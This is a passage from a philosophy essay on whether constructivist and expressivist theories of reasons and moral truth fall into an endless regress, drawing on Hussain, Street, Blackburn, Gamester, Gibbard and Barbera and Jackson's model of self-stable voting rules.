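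Some constructivists have limited aims. John Rawls argued for principles of justice by asking what people would accept from a fair starting position, but he took it as given that citizens are free and equal. Other constructivists want to explain every claim about reasons for action and to offer an alternative to established theories such as realism, non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that claims about value express attitudes and don't state facts) and error theory (on which all such claims are false). Hussain (2012) argues in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* that this ambition leads to a regress in which nothing makes one claim about reasons correct and its denial incorrect.

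### Nothing more to it than that

Let P be any claim about value or about reasons for action. S stands for the people who follow the procedure, R for the procedure and C for the conditions. O(P) is an outcome that favours P, such as a verdict that P. Slightly reworded, Hussain's schema is:

*There is nothing more to its being the case that P than that S, by following R in C, would produce O(P).*

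The schema uses "would" because perhaps nobody will ever carry out the procedure. The phrase "nothing more" excludes realists, as "because" does in the idealizing view. Most people are constructivists in this sense about the laws of cricket. The members of the Marylebone Cricket Club make the laws by voting, and there is no deeper fact about cricket that they could get wrong.

To apply the schema to reasons, a constructivist has to say who S are and what they do. Suppose that Bishop Stubbs's irrationality consists only in the fact that most of a thousand people with normal memories would call him irrational after reading all his letters. Psychologists could in principle find out whether they would. This account is a naturalist reduction, because it explains claims about reasons by facts that the sciences could study. Hussain has no argument against such reductions, and he suggests that Railton's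 account of a person's good may be one. But naturalist realists already hold theories of this type, so an ambitious constructivist who wants a new type of theory has to look elsewhere.

She could require the readers to be sensible and to give each fact the weight it deserves. But "sensible" and "deserves" are normative words, at least if being sensible means responding well to reasons. We then have to ask what makes it true that sensible readers would reach a certain verdict. If a realist can answer this by citing independent facts about what is sensible, the theory is realism with an extra step. If a non-cognitivist has the right account of "sensible", it is a form of non-cognitivism.

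Hussain mentions an intermediate option, in which the procedure relies only on standards for forming beliefs, such as those for weighing evidence. This would reduce reasons for action to reasons for belief, which he suspects few people think possible.

The ambitious constructivist has a reply, because her schema covers all claims about reasons for action, including those about her own procedure. Let Q be the claim that S, by following R in C, would produce O(P). On her schema, the truth of Q consists only in the fact that S, by following R in C, would produce O(Q). If we ask what that fact consists in, she gives the same kind of answer. Hussain calls this position "constructivism all the way down".

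The constructivist can't easily stop after one application. If she doesn't say what makes it the case that the procedure yields P, the realist and the non-cognitivist are free to give their own explanations. She also can't say that the procedure's yielding P consists in its yielding P, since that doesn't tell us what sort of fact it is. She therefore needs a new constructivist answer at every level.

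Like the ratification regress, this one concerns what makes a claim right, not how anyone could find out. Two people may be equally sure that there is a table in front of them and still disagree about whether the table's being there consists only in an arrangement of atoms or partly in how people treat it. Hussain asks the same kind of question about the bishop.

### Two sequences about a bishop

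Hussain now writes out what the constructivist has to say about the claim that Stubbs was irrational and about its denial.

| Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|
| A1. Bishop Stubbs was irrational. | B1. Bishop Stubbs was not irrational. |
| A2. S, by following R in C, would produce O(A1). | B2. S, by following R in C, would produce O(B1). |
| A3. S, by following R in C, would produce O(A2). | B3. S, by following R in C, would produce O(B2). |
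| And so on. | And so on. |

In both sequences, the truth of each line consists only in the truth of the line below it. We can't explain why A1 and B1 don't both hold by saying that sensible readers would in fact reach one verdict and not the other, because to say that they would reach the verdict against Stubbs is just to assert A2. A2 consists only in A3, and A3 only in A4, so we never reach a line that holds for some other reason. The same is true of B. If one sequence holds and the other fails, something must make the difference, and the theory leaves nothing that could.

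Suppose we add, as a matter of logic, that Stubbs was either irrational or not, and not both. Then exactly one sequence holds, but we can't tell from logic which one. Priest's row of active or passive objects has the same defect.

A constructivist can have the readers consider what Stubbs did. Suppose he had a toothache, wanted it to stop, knew a dentist could stop it, had nothing against going and stayed at home. In everyday life this would settle the matter. But on the constructivist's view it counts against Stubbs only if sensible readers would treat it as counting against him, and whether they would is again a question about A2. If she says instead that behaving this way simply is being irrational, she has gone back to a reduction.

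Hussain remarks that on constructivism all the way down, Stubbs would be both rational and irrational, or neither, for all of us. This difficulty differs from relativism about rationality, since a relativist might say that Stubbs was irrational by the standards of his family and rational by those of his bishopric.

### Russell's bishop

Hussain took the bishop from Bertrand Russell, who used him in a 1906–7 paper against the theory that truth is coherence. Harold Joachim had argued that only the whole system of truth is completely true, and that separate statements are only partly true. On his account, people err when they confidently take a partly true statement to be completely true. In the version of the paper reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*, Russell applies this to a jury in a murder trial. He concludes that either verdict would be right if the jurors remembered Joachim's philosophy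 and wrong if they forgot it.

His more lasting objection concerns the statement that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. A coherence theorist rejects it because it doesn't fit with everything else we know about Stubbs. But someone could make up a system of false statements that it does fit, and that system might be as coherent as a good novel. To prefer the system in which Stubbs was never hanged, we have to rely on some of its statements being true in the ordinary sense, and the theory hasn't explained that sense.

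Ralph Walker thought this too quick. Coherence theorists say that a statement is true if it fits the system people believe, not just any system, and nobody believes the novel in which Bishop Stubbs is hanged for murder. Walker then revived the objection one level up by asking what makes it true that people believe one system and not the other. If all truth is coherence, this must be true because it coheres with what people believe. But we can add to the novel the statement that people believe Stubbs was hanged, then the statement that people believe that they believe it, and so on. The novel then includes, at every level, the claim that people believe it, just as our actual beliefs do. Walker argued that we can tell the two apart only if it is a plain fact that people hold certain beliefs, and that a pure coherence theorist can't allow plain facts of that kind.

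The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* doubts that Walker's argument succeeds. A theory about what makes every statement true should also apply to statements about coherence, so we should expect an endless series of such statements. The rival theory, that truth is correspondence to the facts, produces an endless series too. James Young argues that coherence theorists can accept that people in fact hold certain beliefs, and still say that the statement reporting this is true because it coheres with those beliefs.

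Young's defence may save the coherence theory, but Hussain shows that it wouldn't save the constructivist. The defence separates the facts from what makes statements about them true, and the constructivist's problem is with the facts. She can hold any theory of truth, including correspondence, without solving it. If "Stubbs was irrational" is true because it corresponds to a fact, she still has to say what that fact consists in.

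### Why the truth series is no help

Gottlob Frege argued against attempts to define truth by using an endless series like the harmless one about its being true that snow is white. We can construct such a series from the claim that Stubbs was irrational, and another from the claim that he wasn't. Nobody concludes from these series that nothing settles whether he was irrational. So perhaps Hussain's argument proves too much, since it seems to count against these two innocent series as well as the constructivist's.

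Hussain replies that the truth series isn't meant to explain what it is for Stubbs to have been irrational. That is left to some other account, and once the first claim holds, the later ones follow. But the constructivist's series is supposed to be that account. Each line explains what the line above it consists in, so she can't say that A1 holds independently and the rest of the series follows from it.

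He doesn't claim to have proved constructivism all the way down impossible, and he says it would take much more work to show that we are even close to a proof. He has stated the problem abstractly, and he allows that a more detailed theory might contain a reply. Still, it is hard to see what the reply could be. Something has to make A hold and B fail, and it would have to be a stopping point, because B can appeal to the next line just as well as A can.

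### What is involved in valuing

Street offers one. On the definition that Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for Ana to do something if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that a judgement withstands scrutiny if it follows, in a sense Street specifies, from Ana's other judgements together with the ordinary facts, whether or not she ever thinks it through. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) describes constructivism in terms of a practical standpoint and rejects the usual description of it as a theory about procedures.

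She illustrates the theory with two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither has made a mistake, because neither has any other values by which its one value could be wrong. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous.

We need rules to get from what the organisms value to what they should eat, and the regress could easily start again there. If one rule is that those who value an end should take the necessary means, we can ask what makes that rule correct. Street answers that the rule is part of what it is to value something. In the same way, having a child is part of what it is to be a parent, so someone with no children can't be even a bad parent. Greif gives the example of a man who says he absolutely must be home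 before midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and thinks he has no reason whatever to catch it. In Street's view, he isn't judging badly, because he hasn't judged that he must be home. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), this is also her answer to the charge that she explains some judgements about reasons by presupposing others.

Unlike Korsgaard, Street doesn't think valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity. Greif borrows the example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants to inflict as much pain as possible. If Caligula has his facts right, on Street's theory he has most reason to torture people. She accepts that someone who had entered the world with radically different values would have had radically different reasons.

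### Has the regress stopped?

The theory may still invite the regress. *Two Essays on Constructivism* (Sankaran 2014) explains a version that Dale Dorsey raised against Street, using Sankaran's dog, Hastings, as the example. On this theory, "I should pet Hastings" is true because it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Sankaran's other judgements. If the claim that it withstands scrutiny is true only because that claim also withstands scrutiny, we have another of Hussain's sequences. Dorsey concluded that Street needs a coherence theory of truth.

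Sankaran wants to avoid that, so he lets other people help determine what a person's judgements imply. Many American Christians once defended slavery. According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Sankaran follows, opponents of slavery changed minds by showing that it was inconsistent with the Christianity its defenders already professed. In Sankaran's view, arguments like this settle what people's commitments require.

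Arguments like these do change minds, but it isn't clear how they stop the regress. Sankaran denies that a person's reasons are whatever everyone agrees they are, because he thinks a whole community can be wrong. He says her reasons depend on which commitments other people *ought* to attribute to her. But a claim about what people ought to attribute is itself normative, so we can ask what makes it true.

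The simplest way to stop the regress is to treat the facts about Ana as plain facts. A psychologist could in principle discover what she values, and we could work out what further commitments this involves by thinking about the concept of valuing. Hussain's symmetry disappears, because Stubbs either wanted his toothache to stop or didn't, and this doesn't depend on what any further judges would say. A coherence theory limited to morals avoids Walker's objection in a similar way. It can treat facts about which moral beliefs people hold as ordinary facts, and use coherence only to explain which of those beliefs are true.

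But this looks like the naturalist reduction that ambitious constructivists wanted to avoid. Michael Ridge reads Street as a reductive realist for whom people's reasons depend on what they would want if certain of their desires were more coherent. Street denies that she is trying to give a reduction, in non-normative terms, of what it is for one thing to count in favour of another, and Sankaran argues that Ridge has misread her. But if Street is right, Hussain's question arises again. Suppose we need normative terms to say what it is for Ana to judge that something is a reason. Then facts about her judgements are among the facts the theory has to construct, so the construction can't start from them.

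A reduction matters little if the only question is whether a standard of value can avoid an endless regress. It would make the theory less novel, but it wouldn't show that the theory is false. It would be a more serious problem if what valuing involves had no authority over people, or settled too few questions about value.

### A chess game in a collapsing building

Enoch questioned the authority of any norm that comes from the nature of action or agency. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) sets out this challenge before trying to answer it. The aim of chess is checkmate, and anyone without that aim isn't playing chess. The aim makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player ought to leave, whatever the correct move is. The rules of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play.

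Enoch thinks the same is true of being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks whatever feature is supposed to give agents their norms, and asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent. If there is a reason, it doesn't come from agency, and if there is none, it is unclear why the norms of agency should matter to anybody. He aimed the objection at Korsgaard and David Velleman, but it applies to Street's rules too. Suppose a man pursues his ends much as other people do, except that on Sundays he sees no reason to take the necessary means to them. Street can say that on Sundays he isn't valuing, but the man can reply that he prefers doing this other thing and ask what is wrong with it.

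Korsgaard answers that we can't escape agency, since even choosing not to act is something we do. Silverstein is unconvinced, because a person can easily escape agency by taking a sleeping pill. Taking the pill is an action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in his office in order to leave it doesn't make his office inescapable. Enoch adds that being inescapable doesn't give a thing authority. Someone falling from a great height can't stop, but that only makes it pointless for her to ask whether she should be falling.

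Silverstein has a better reply, which depends on who is asking. An agent might wonder whether to go on being one, for example when she considers a general anaesthetic or a third martini. The norms of agency can answer this sensible question, sometimes by telling her to stop, just as a driving manual can tell a tired driver to stop driving without undermining itself. A being that isn't an agent doesn't reason about what to do, so it can't be asking for a reason to do anything. Silverstein concludes that questions about our reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends a related position, that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

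This reply suits Street well. She doesn't claim that anyone ought to value things, and she accepts that a person who stopped valuing altogether would no longer have reasons. If the man who ignores means on Sundays asks on a Sunday what reason he has to change, he presumably wants an answer that could bear on what he does. He is then relying on the kind of connection between ends and means that he says he doesn't need.

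But the reply protects only rules that people must already follow to ask for reasons at all. It is strong for a minimal rule like "take the necessary means", although even there Michael Bratman has pointed out that philosophers, including Street, have stated the rule in different ways. The reply becomes weaker with every rule Street adds to make the theory more informative.

### Which value comes first?

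Greif argues that Street has to add assumptions to her constructivism. Suppose Alex enjoys smoking and also wants to be healthy in old age. If we judge his smoking by his wish for health, he has reason to give up cigarettes, but if we judge that wish by his enjoyment of smoking, he has reason to give up the wish. Street says that we should begin with the judgements a person holds most strongly, because they are more truly that person's own.

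This is sensible advice, but Greif asks whether it is part of what valuing is. Suppose Alex cares more about his health than about smoking but reasons from his love of smoking anyway. He may be valuing badly, but he is surely still valuing. Otherwise he couldn't underrate his health, because if he gave it too little weight he would no longer be valuing and so would make no mistake about value. Street wants people to be capable of that mistake. So the priority of strong values seems to be a substantive norm, and the theory cannot explain what makes it correct.

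The rule is also incomplete. Greif imagines a woman who conceals that she is a lesbian. She has one strong value on one side and several weaker ones on the other, including her religion and her fear of rejection. We may have opinions about whether the weaker values add up and can together outweigh the strong one, but we didn't form those opinions by thinking about what the word "valuing" means.

Street herself says that if the result depended on an arbitrary order, there would be no fact about what the person's reasons are. Greif infers that unless people have views about the order in which to consider their values, they have no reasons at all. That goes too far, because Alex has a reason not to drink from a bottle of petrol whether we start with his health or his smoking, since he can't enjoy a cigarette if he is dead. A constructivist could say that people have the reasons that follow on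 every order, and that there is no fact about the rest. She would give up a good deal, including an answer about Alex's cigarettes, but she could still say that he has a reason not to drink the petrol.

Greif also questions how much room the theory leaves for error. Street suggests that Alex may be underrating his health because he has projects planned for his seventies that he can't carry out if he is ill. Suppose Alex understands this perfectly, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Greif asks how we could tell whether he has made a mistake by his own standards or has simply changed them. If we can't, he argues, a constructivist isn't entitled to say that people make such mistakes. But this objection confuses what makes Alex wrong with how we could find out. If he still cares about those projects as much as he did, he is making a mistake, even if nobody can tell that he still cares.

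Constructivism may also apply to itself. Greif points out that because Street treats reasons for belief as she treats reasons for action, her view implies that some people may have good reason to accept constructivism and others none. Guardo argues that this conflicts with her claim that constructivism is true from every possible standpoint. Street could keep her view of reasons for action and give up her view of reasons for belief, but she would then have to accept that some reasons don't depend on anyone's standpoint.

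The most important objection for the altruist is that mistakes can create reasons. Suppose altruism fits well with everything else she values, but a bad argument persuades her that it doesn't, and she gives it up. She then drops some of the values that had supported it. If she has no more facts to learn and nothing she still values favours altruism, she now has no reason to take it up again. Greif finds it hard to take reasons seriously if they can come about in this way. Street could answer that everyone's values have a history, usually with some bad arguments in it. That is true, but on her theory an orator who can talk anyone into anything could remove a person's reasons for holding a value by also talking them out of every other value that supports it.

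## Moral error as what improvement would change

Someone who still cares about strangers would probably call the orator's victim mistaken, even if the victim has no values left that count against his new view. Expressivists can make sense of this because they hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval or a plan to act, and don't describe moral facts. On this view, a bystander who calls the victim's selfishness wrong is expressing her own opposition to it, which she can do even if none of his values count against it.

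If a moral judgment expresses an attitude that describes nothing, it is hard to see how the person making it could be mistaken. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer were willing to give up moral truth and knowledge, but Simon Blackburn wanted to keep them. In what he calls quasi-realism, he starts from attitudes alone and tries to earn the right to talk about moral truth and error as realists do.

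Perhaps "it is true that eating meat is wrong" is just another way of saying that eating meat is wrong, in which case anyone who can say the second can say the first. Gamester points out in *Fallibility without Facts* (*Ergo*, 2021) that this doesn't help people make sense of the possibility that they are mistaken. Suppose Tom sees nothing wrong with eating meat. He can add that his view is true and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, but he still can't explain what he would be thinking if he thought he might be mistaken himself.

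### What Tom is worried about

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn starts from qualities he admires: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this view, when Tom wonders whether he is wrong about meat, he is wondering whether he would change his mind if, for example, he knew more about slaughterhouses or could better imagine being a pig. Gamester calls this the Instability Proposal. A change of mind after a blow to the head wouldn't count, because Tom doesn't regard the blow as an improvement.

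The improved Tom resembles a panel, but Blackburn uses him only to explain what goes on in the actual Tom's mind when he has doubts. On the idealizing view, eating meat would be wrong because the improved Tom would condemn it. An expressivist who thinks that eating meat is wrong can instead say that it is wrong because of what happens to the pigs.

### When improvements branch

Blackburn had come closer to defining moral truth in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He imagined someone taking every possible opportunity to improve an outlook, and called the resulting best possible set of attitudes M*. A moral judgement would be true if it belonged to M*.

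This assumes there is only one best possible set. Improvement might instead branch like a tree, so that one person could develop into either of two admirable judges who disagree. Blackburn took his example from Hume, who described a young man who loves Ovid and an older man who prefers Tacitus. If neither reader can improve further, one best outlook seems to include "Ovid is better than Tacitus" and another seems to include its denial.

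Blackburn replied that if the young man realizes that someone with equally good taste prefers Tacitus, he has a reason to stop claiming that Ovid is better, though he may go on enjoying Ovid more. The older man has the same reason to stop claiming that Tacitus is better. Both can then agree that the two writers are equally good, and the branches rejoin.

This works well for poets because both readers can accept the compromise. It works less well for an altruist whom a novel would turn into an egoist. She counts sympathy among the qualities of a good judge, so she thinks the egoist she might become has lost something. The egoist thinks the altruist is sentimental. Neither regards the other as an equally good judge, so neither has Blackburn's reason to compromise. Each would put her own outlook at the top of the tree and the other's on a lower branch.

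### Rebuilding the boat

Tom might also wonder whether his idea of improvement is any good. He thinks greater sensitivity would make him a better judge, but a slaughterhouse worker might call it squeamishness. Tom favours sensitivity because of his present outlook, which may itself need improving, including his view of what counts as an improvement. If he checks his standards by asking whether they would survive improvement, he needs further standards to judge what would improve them.

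Gamester describes two ways a person's standards might be organized. They could form a hierarchy, in which second-order standards govern ordinary moral judgements, third-order standards govern the second-order ones, and so on. The hierarchy would either have no end or stop at standards that nothing governs, and Gamester thinks it would be unclear how anyone could make sense of those final standards being mistaken. He prefers Otto Neurath's image, which Blackburn also uses, of a boat that its sailors have to repair at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Tom might use his respect for consistency to examine his feelings about animals, and later use what he has learned about feelings to ask whether he cares too much about consistency.

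That is a good answer for Tom, who wants to find out what to think. He never has to check all his standards at once, and he doesn't need a higher standard to approve each one. But the ratification regress is about what makes a verdict right, and the boat comparison doesn't explain that, since two crews could each repair their boat carefully and end up with very different boats.

Blackburn answers that "improvement" is itself a moral word. To call a change in Tom an improvement is to approve of it, and people can approve of things only from within their own outlook. In 2009 he wrote that he was offering an account of worrying about being in moral error, and that if a theorist asks him what moral error itself is, he is "not very forthcoming". He is therefore not offering a definition of moral truth that we could complete by defining "improvement".

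Blackburn avoids the ambitious constructivist's endless series of panels by never saying that a moral claim is true because an improved judge would accept it. He hasn't shown that an endless series could set a standard, or found a good place for one to stop. If asked what makes one outlook better than another, he will answer with ordinary moral arguments, perhaps about cruelty or ignorance.

Gamester finds this unsatisfying. We were puzzled about how attitudes could be correct or incorrect at all, and it doesn't help much to be told to settle the question by forming more attitudes. He says the reply takes us round "in a tight circle". The complaint is fair if we expected a theory of correctness. Expressivists can consistently refuse to give one, since they never said that moral judgements are made correct by anything such a theory could describe. But idealizers can't give the same reply,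 because they do say what makes things valuable.

### Egan's charge of smugness

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), accepts that Blackburn's account explains many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it breaks down for one kind, which he calls fundamental. Suppose a moral view is stable if no improvement would lead the person who holds it to give it up. The argument then goes roughly like this:

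1. For Tom to think that he may be wrong is for him to think that improvement might change his view.
2. If his view is stable, no improvement would change it.
3. So Tom can't make sense of the possibility that his view is stable and also wrong.
4. He can make sense of this possibility for other people, because someone who starts from different standards may become settled in a view that Tom rejects.
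5. Tom must therefore regard himself as immune to a kind of error that other people can make.

Suppose Tom's neighbour Vera thinks that eating meat is wrong, Tom disagrees, and both of their views are stable. Tom can think that Vera has improved herself as far as she can, by her own standards, and is still mistaken, but he can't think this about himself. Vera can think the same of Tom, but not of herself. Blackburn thought it would be smug to exempt himself from other people's defects, and Egan argues that Blackburn's theory commits him to a similar exemption.

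Blackburn said in his 2009 reply that he had no account of error itself to offer. If so, he claimed only that people who worry about being wrong are worrying about what improvement would do to their views, not that a stable view can't be wrong. Gamester agrees with Sebastian Köhler that the objection returns even on this reading. If Tom is worrying only about what improvement would do to his view, he has nothing left to worry about once he supposes that the view is stable. Yet he can still suppose that Vera's view is stable and think her mistaken. The asymmetry is now in what Tom can think, and it seems no less smug.

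Michael Ridge tried to remove this difference between Tom's view and Vera's by comparing Tom's belief that his view is stable with the belief that a pen would fall if someone dropped it. We can believe that the pen would fall and still allow that it could fail to. Similarly, Tom can believe that his view is stable and still allow that it could be mistaken. Gamester replies that when we allow that the pen could fail to fall, we are thinking of a situation in which it doesn't fall. When Tom allows that his view could be mistaken, he is thinking of a situation in which it isn't stable. He still can't think of a situation in which his own view is both stable and mistaken, though he can think of one in which Vera's is.

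Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, imagines clever aliens in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as strange and rather horrible. He sees no point in saying that they are wrong and he is right, because he thinks moral questions arise only among people who are trying to live together. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the aliens came to Earth. Lenman's reason does not seem to apply to Tom and Vera, who already live next door to each other.

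### A definition after all

Gamester tries to provide the theory of correctness that Blackburn declined to give. He says that one outlook is accessible from another if a person could get from the second to the first by a series of changes, each of which is an improvement by the standards the person holds just before making it. In symbols, where x > y means that outlook x is accessible from outlook y:

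*x > y if x is better than y by y's standards, or if there is some outlook z such that x > z and z is better than y by y's standards.*

Let W be the set containing Tom's present outlook and every outlook accessible from it. An outlook is a stable point for a judgement if it includes that judgement and no further improvement would remove it. W favours a judgement if every outlook in W either is a stable point for that judgement or can still lead to one. On the first version of Gamester's theory, a moral judgement is determinately correct if and only if W favours it, and determinately incorrect if and only if W favours its denial. If W favours neither, the question has no determinate answer.

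We can apply this to the altruist and her own W. Suppose she thinks that both reading widely and protecting her sympathy would make her a better judge. She could read the novel and permanently become an egoist, or leave it unread and permanently remain an altruist. Since she couldn't then move from either position to the other, W favours neither altruism nor egoism. Gamester says that when inquiry could lead someone to either answer, she might as well flip a coin.

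A more serious difficulty is that a series of improvements can take someone to an outlook he would have rejected at the start. Suppose Tom thinks he would judge better if he were less easily upset. Once he is calmer, he decides to ignore his feelings about animals, and later his feelings about other people. Each change is an improvement by the standards he holds when he makes it, so the final outlook is accessible from the first, even though it would have appalled him at the start. If he could always reach that outlook and nothing could then lead him back, indifference to other people would be determinately correct. Blackburn can avoid this result by saying that the later changes weren't improvements.

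According to what Gamester calls the Limited Fallibility Objection, his theory rules out W favouring a false judgement, yet it makes sense to suppose that W does. He answers that Tom can make sense of this by imagining that expressivism is false. If there were independent moral facts, Tom's best efforts might miss them. But if expressivism is true, Gamester sees no reason to allow for a false judgement that even the best possible inquiry would support, since taking that possibility seriously would undermine ordinary moral thinking.

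The first part of this answer explains well why the supposition seems to make sense, but it less clearly captures what people fear. Someone brought up among slaveholders may wonder whether his upbringing has damaged him so badly that no amount of honest reflection would correct it. He seems to be worried about himself, and he need not have an opinion on whether expressivism is true.

So far the theory uses only Tom's W, which would make Vera wrong simply because she isn't Tom. This is Egan's Smugness Objection. Gamester thinks Tom can fairly favour his own outlook if Vera's is worse by his standards, perhaps because she is less informed or less imaginative, but that favouring it would be arbitrary if hers is no worse. Gamester therefore combines the outlooks accessible to Tom with those accessible to Vera, and counts a judgement as determinately correct only if both sets favour it. If Tom's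 set favours eating meat and Vera's favours giving it up, neither is determinately right.

Gamester then extends this to everyone whose outlook is reasonable. Tom may currently be wrong about who is reasonable, so Gamester includes the people Tom would judge reasonable after successful inquiry. Any good argument that Tom has left out a reasonable person gives him a reason to include that person.

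This removes the smugness between people who respect each other's judgement. It does not address Street's consistent Caligula, who may think that sympathy makes people worse judges and that more inquiry would confirm this. He could exclude everyone who objects to torture and conclude that torture is determinately correct. Tom can apply the same theory and reach the opposite conclusion, because the theory stops the regress at the standards of whoever is using it. Gamester accepts this kind of asymmetry because it rests on principles, but Caligula's exclusions also rest on principles.

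It may also leave many moral questions without an answer. Gamester replies that people disagree fundamentally only if improvement *could not* change their minds, and he suspects that defenders of meat-eating always lack some information, sensitivity or coherence. This suspicion is close to the idealizer's hope of convergence, and it isn't evidence that people would converge. He adds that if fundamental disagreement is common, realists are no better off, since they would have to say that many reasonable people can never reach the truth. Gamester later explains indeterminacy itself as resistance to inquiry in *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (2025).

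### Which norms justify the norms?

Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, gave a central place to standards for judging other standards in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his theory, to call something a reason is to express one's acceptance of norms for counting it in favour of acting. He distinguishes accepting a norm from merely being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, the experimenter told people to give another person painful electric shocks. Gibbard thinks they accepted a norm against harming others but were in the grip of norms of obedience and cooperation.

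Tanyi (2017), in *Norm-expressivism and regress*, argues that Gibbard can't sustain this distinction. Tanyi thinks that to accept a norm is to endorse it as justified. Gibbard justifies norms by appealing to higher-order norms about which norms to accept. Some of these describe a good judge, such as the norm of accepting what one would accept in a cool hour. Others specify what norms are for, such as giving life more meaning. Tanyi adapts Blackburn's idea of taking every opportunity for improvement, and counts a norm as justified if it belongs to the set of norms that would result. He then asks what justifies the norms that determine what belongs to the set. Coherence is one such norm, but Blackburn allowed that it is sometimes a virtue to be drawn in two directions.

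Tanyi considers and rejects several ways out:

- The series might be endless but harmless, as when there are infinitely many theorems in geometry, although nobody has proved them all. Tanyi replies that people who are deciding what to do need a justification they can grasp.
- Some norm might justify itself. He borrows David Copp's example, "Accept standards that can be expressed in English in fewer than twenty words!", which passes its own test and is absurd.
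- Rejecting a basic norm might cost too much. Gibbard says that someone who rejects consistency has opted out of normative discussion. Tanyi answers that a critic can reject Gibbard's argument because he is looking for a better one.
- Two norms might support each other. Linda Radzik proposes one norm that tells people to accept what they would endorse on reflection, and another that tells them to accept the standards they reflect with. The first supports the second, and the second supports the first. Tanyi objects that someone who distrusts his own way of reflecting gains nothing from learning that it approves of itself.

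These are good objections to any attempt to justify a whole set of norms to someone who doubts all of them, but Gibbard doesn't have to attempt that. His best answer is to combine Neurath's boat with his own account of accepting a norm. On that account, people accept a norm, roughly, when they are disposed to avow it in free discussion and to let it govern what they do. If Milgram's subjects would have spoken up for the norm against harm and disowned the norm of obedience, they accepted the first and were in the grip of the second. We can establish this without justifying either norm.

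The subjects may still want a justification, and they can usually give one. If we keep asking for more, they will come to norms they find self-evident. Gibbard says that to find a norm self-evident is to accept it without feeling any need to doubt or support it, even when somebody challenges it. Tanyi thinks such norms would need a special status that Gibbard hasn't explained. But Gibbard can say they have no special status, and that someone who later doubts one will examine it with the help of the others.

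Tanyi would probably reply that this leaves critics without authority. He uses Gibbard's example of a girl who is fatally starving herself to stay thin and believes she has good reason to. An observer who thinks she is wrong can point out what she will lose and tell her that her norms are crazy. If she understands all this and rejects it, he has no argument left that doesn't rely on norms she has already refused. A realist might not persuade her either, but he could say that there is an independent fact about which of them is right. Gibbard's observer can also say it is a fact that she is wrong, but he would only be expressing his acceptance of his own norms again, and she can say in the same sense that it is a fact that he is wrong.

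## Groups that choose their own rules or members

Gibbard's observer and the starving girl share no procedure for settling which of them is right. Groups that disagree can usually vote. But the members may also disagree about how to vote, and it doesn't help to tell them to choose a voting rule by using the best one, as in Carlsmith's comparison. In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how a group is to choose the rule it will use to choose its constitution. Here the judges are voters with definite preferences, so we can count the votes and see which rules the group would approve when voting under those same rules.

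### Two stable rules for one committee

Barbera and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, treat a voting rule as a threshold, the number of votes it takes to change anything, including the threshold itself. A threshold is self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it. In symbols, where Uᵢ(s) is how much voter i likes threshold s:

*s is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′, the number of voters with Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s) is less than s.*

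Suppose the five members of a committee disagree about how many votes a change should need. One prefers five, two prefer four, and two prefer three. Each member likes a threshold less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

| Threshold in force | Most popular change | Votes for the change | Votes it needs | Does the threshold survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 3 | 5 | 1 | no |
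| 2 | to 3 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 3 | to 4 | 3 | 3 | no |
| 4 | to 3 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | to 4 | 4 | 5 | yes |

If the committee starts with simple majority, three members will vote to raise the threshold to four. The other two would like to return to simple majority, but they now need four votes. Unanimity is also stable, because one member can block the change that the other four want. The committee therefore has two self-stable rules, and the one it ends up with depends on the rule it starts with.

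In Barbera and Jackson's model, the members don't yet know what proposals they will face, but each has some probability of wanting a change when it comes up. The voting threshold a member prefers depends on how that probability compares with the other members'. Even if every member has only a 1 percent chance of supporting any change, they all prefer simple majority, because each is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one.

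Groups with mixed preferences can have stable voting rules that are far apart. Barbera and Jackson describe sixteen voters, of whom five want change 1 percent of the time and eleven want it 99 percent of the time. Thresholds of 6, 12, 13 and 14 votes are all self-stable, but a simple majority of 9 is not. The five cautious voters would like to raise a threshold of 6, and the other eleven would like to lower a threshold of 12, but each group is one vote short.

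Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another of their examples, three of five voters most want a threshold of two, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the three voters who want two can lower it to two. The other two voters can then raise it back to three. None of the other thresholds would last either.

The usual remedy is a stricter rule for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business is stable in every group if changing it takes a unanimous vote, because at least one member always doesn't want a higher threshold and at least one doesn't want a lower one. We could then ask for a rule for amending the amendment rule, and so on. They mention this possibility in a footnote, but their model in effect uses the same amendment rule at every higher level.

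California had the two rules the wrong way round, because school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote until 2000, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent of voters lowered it to 55 percent, so the measure passed with less support than a school bond needed under either the old requirement or the new one.

Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions last, not which are better. The difference matters to an idealizer because a rule can pass the test just by being hard to remove. The committee's unanimity rule passes this way, and so would a panel that let no one overrule it.

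### Nineteen travellers and four rules

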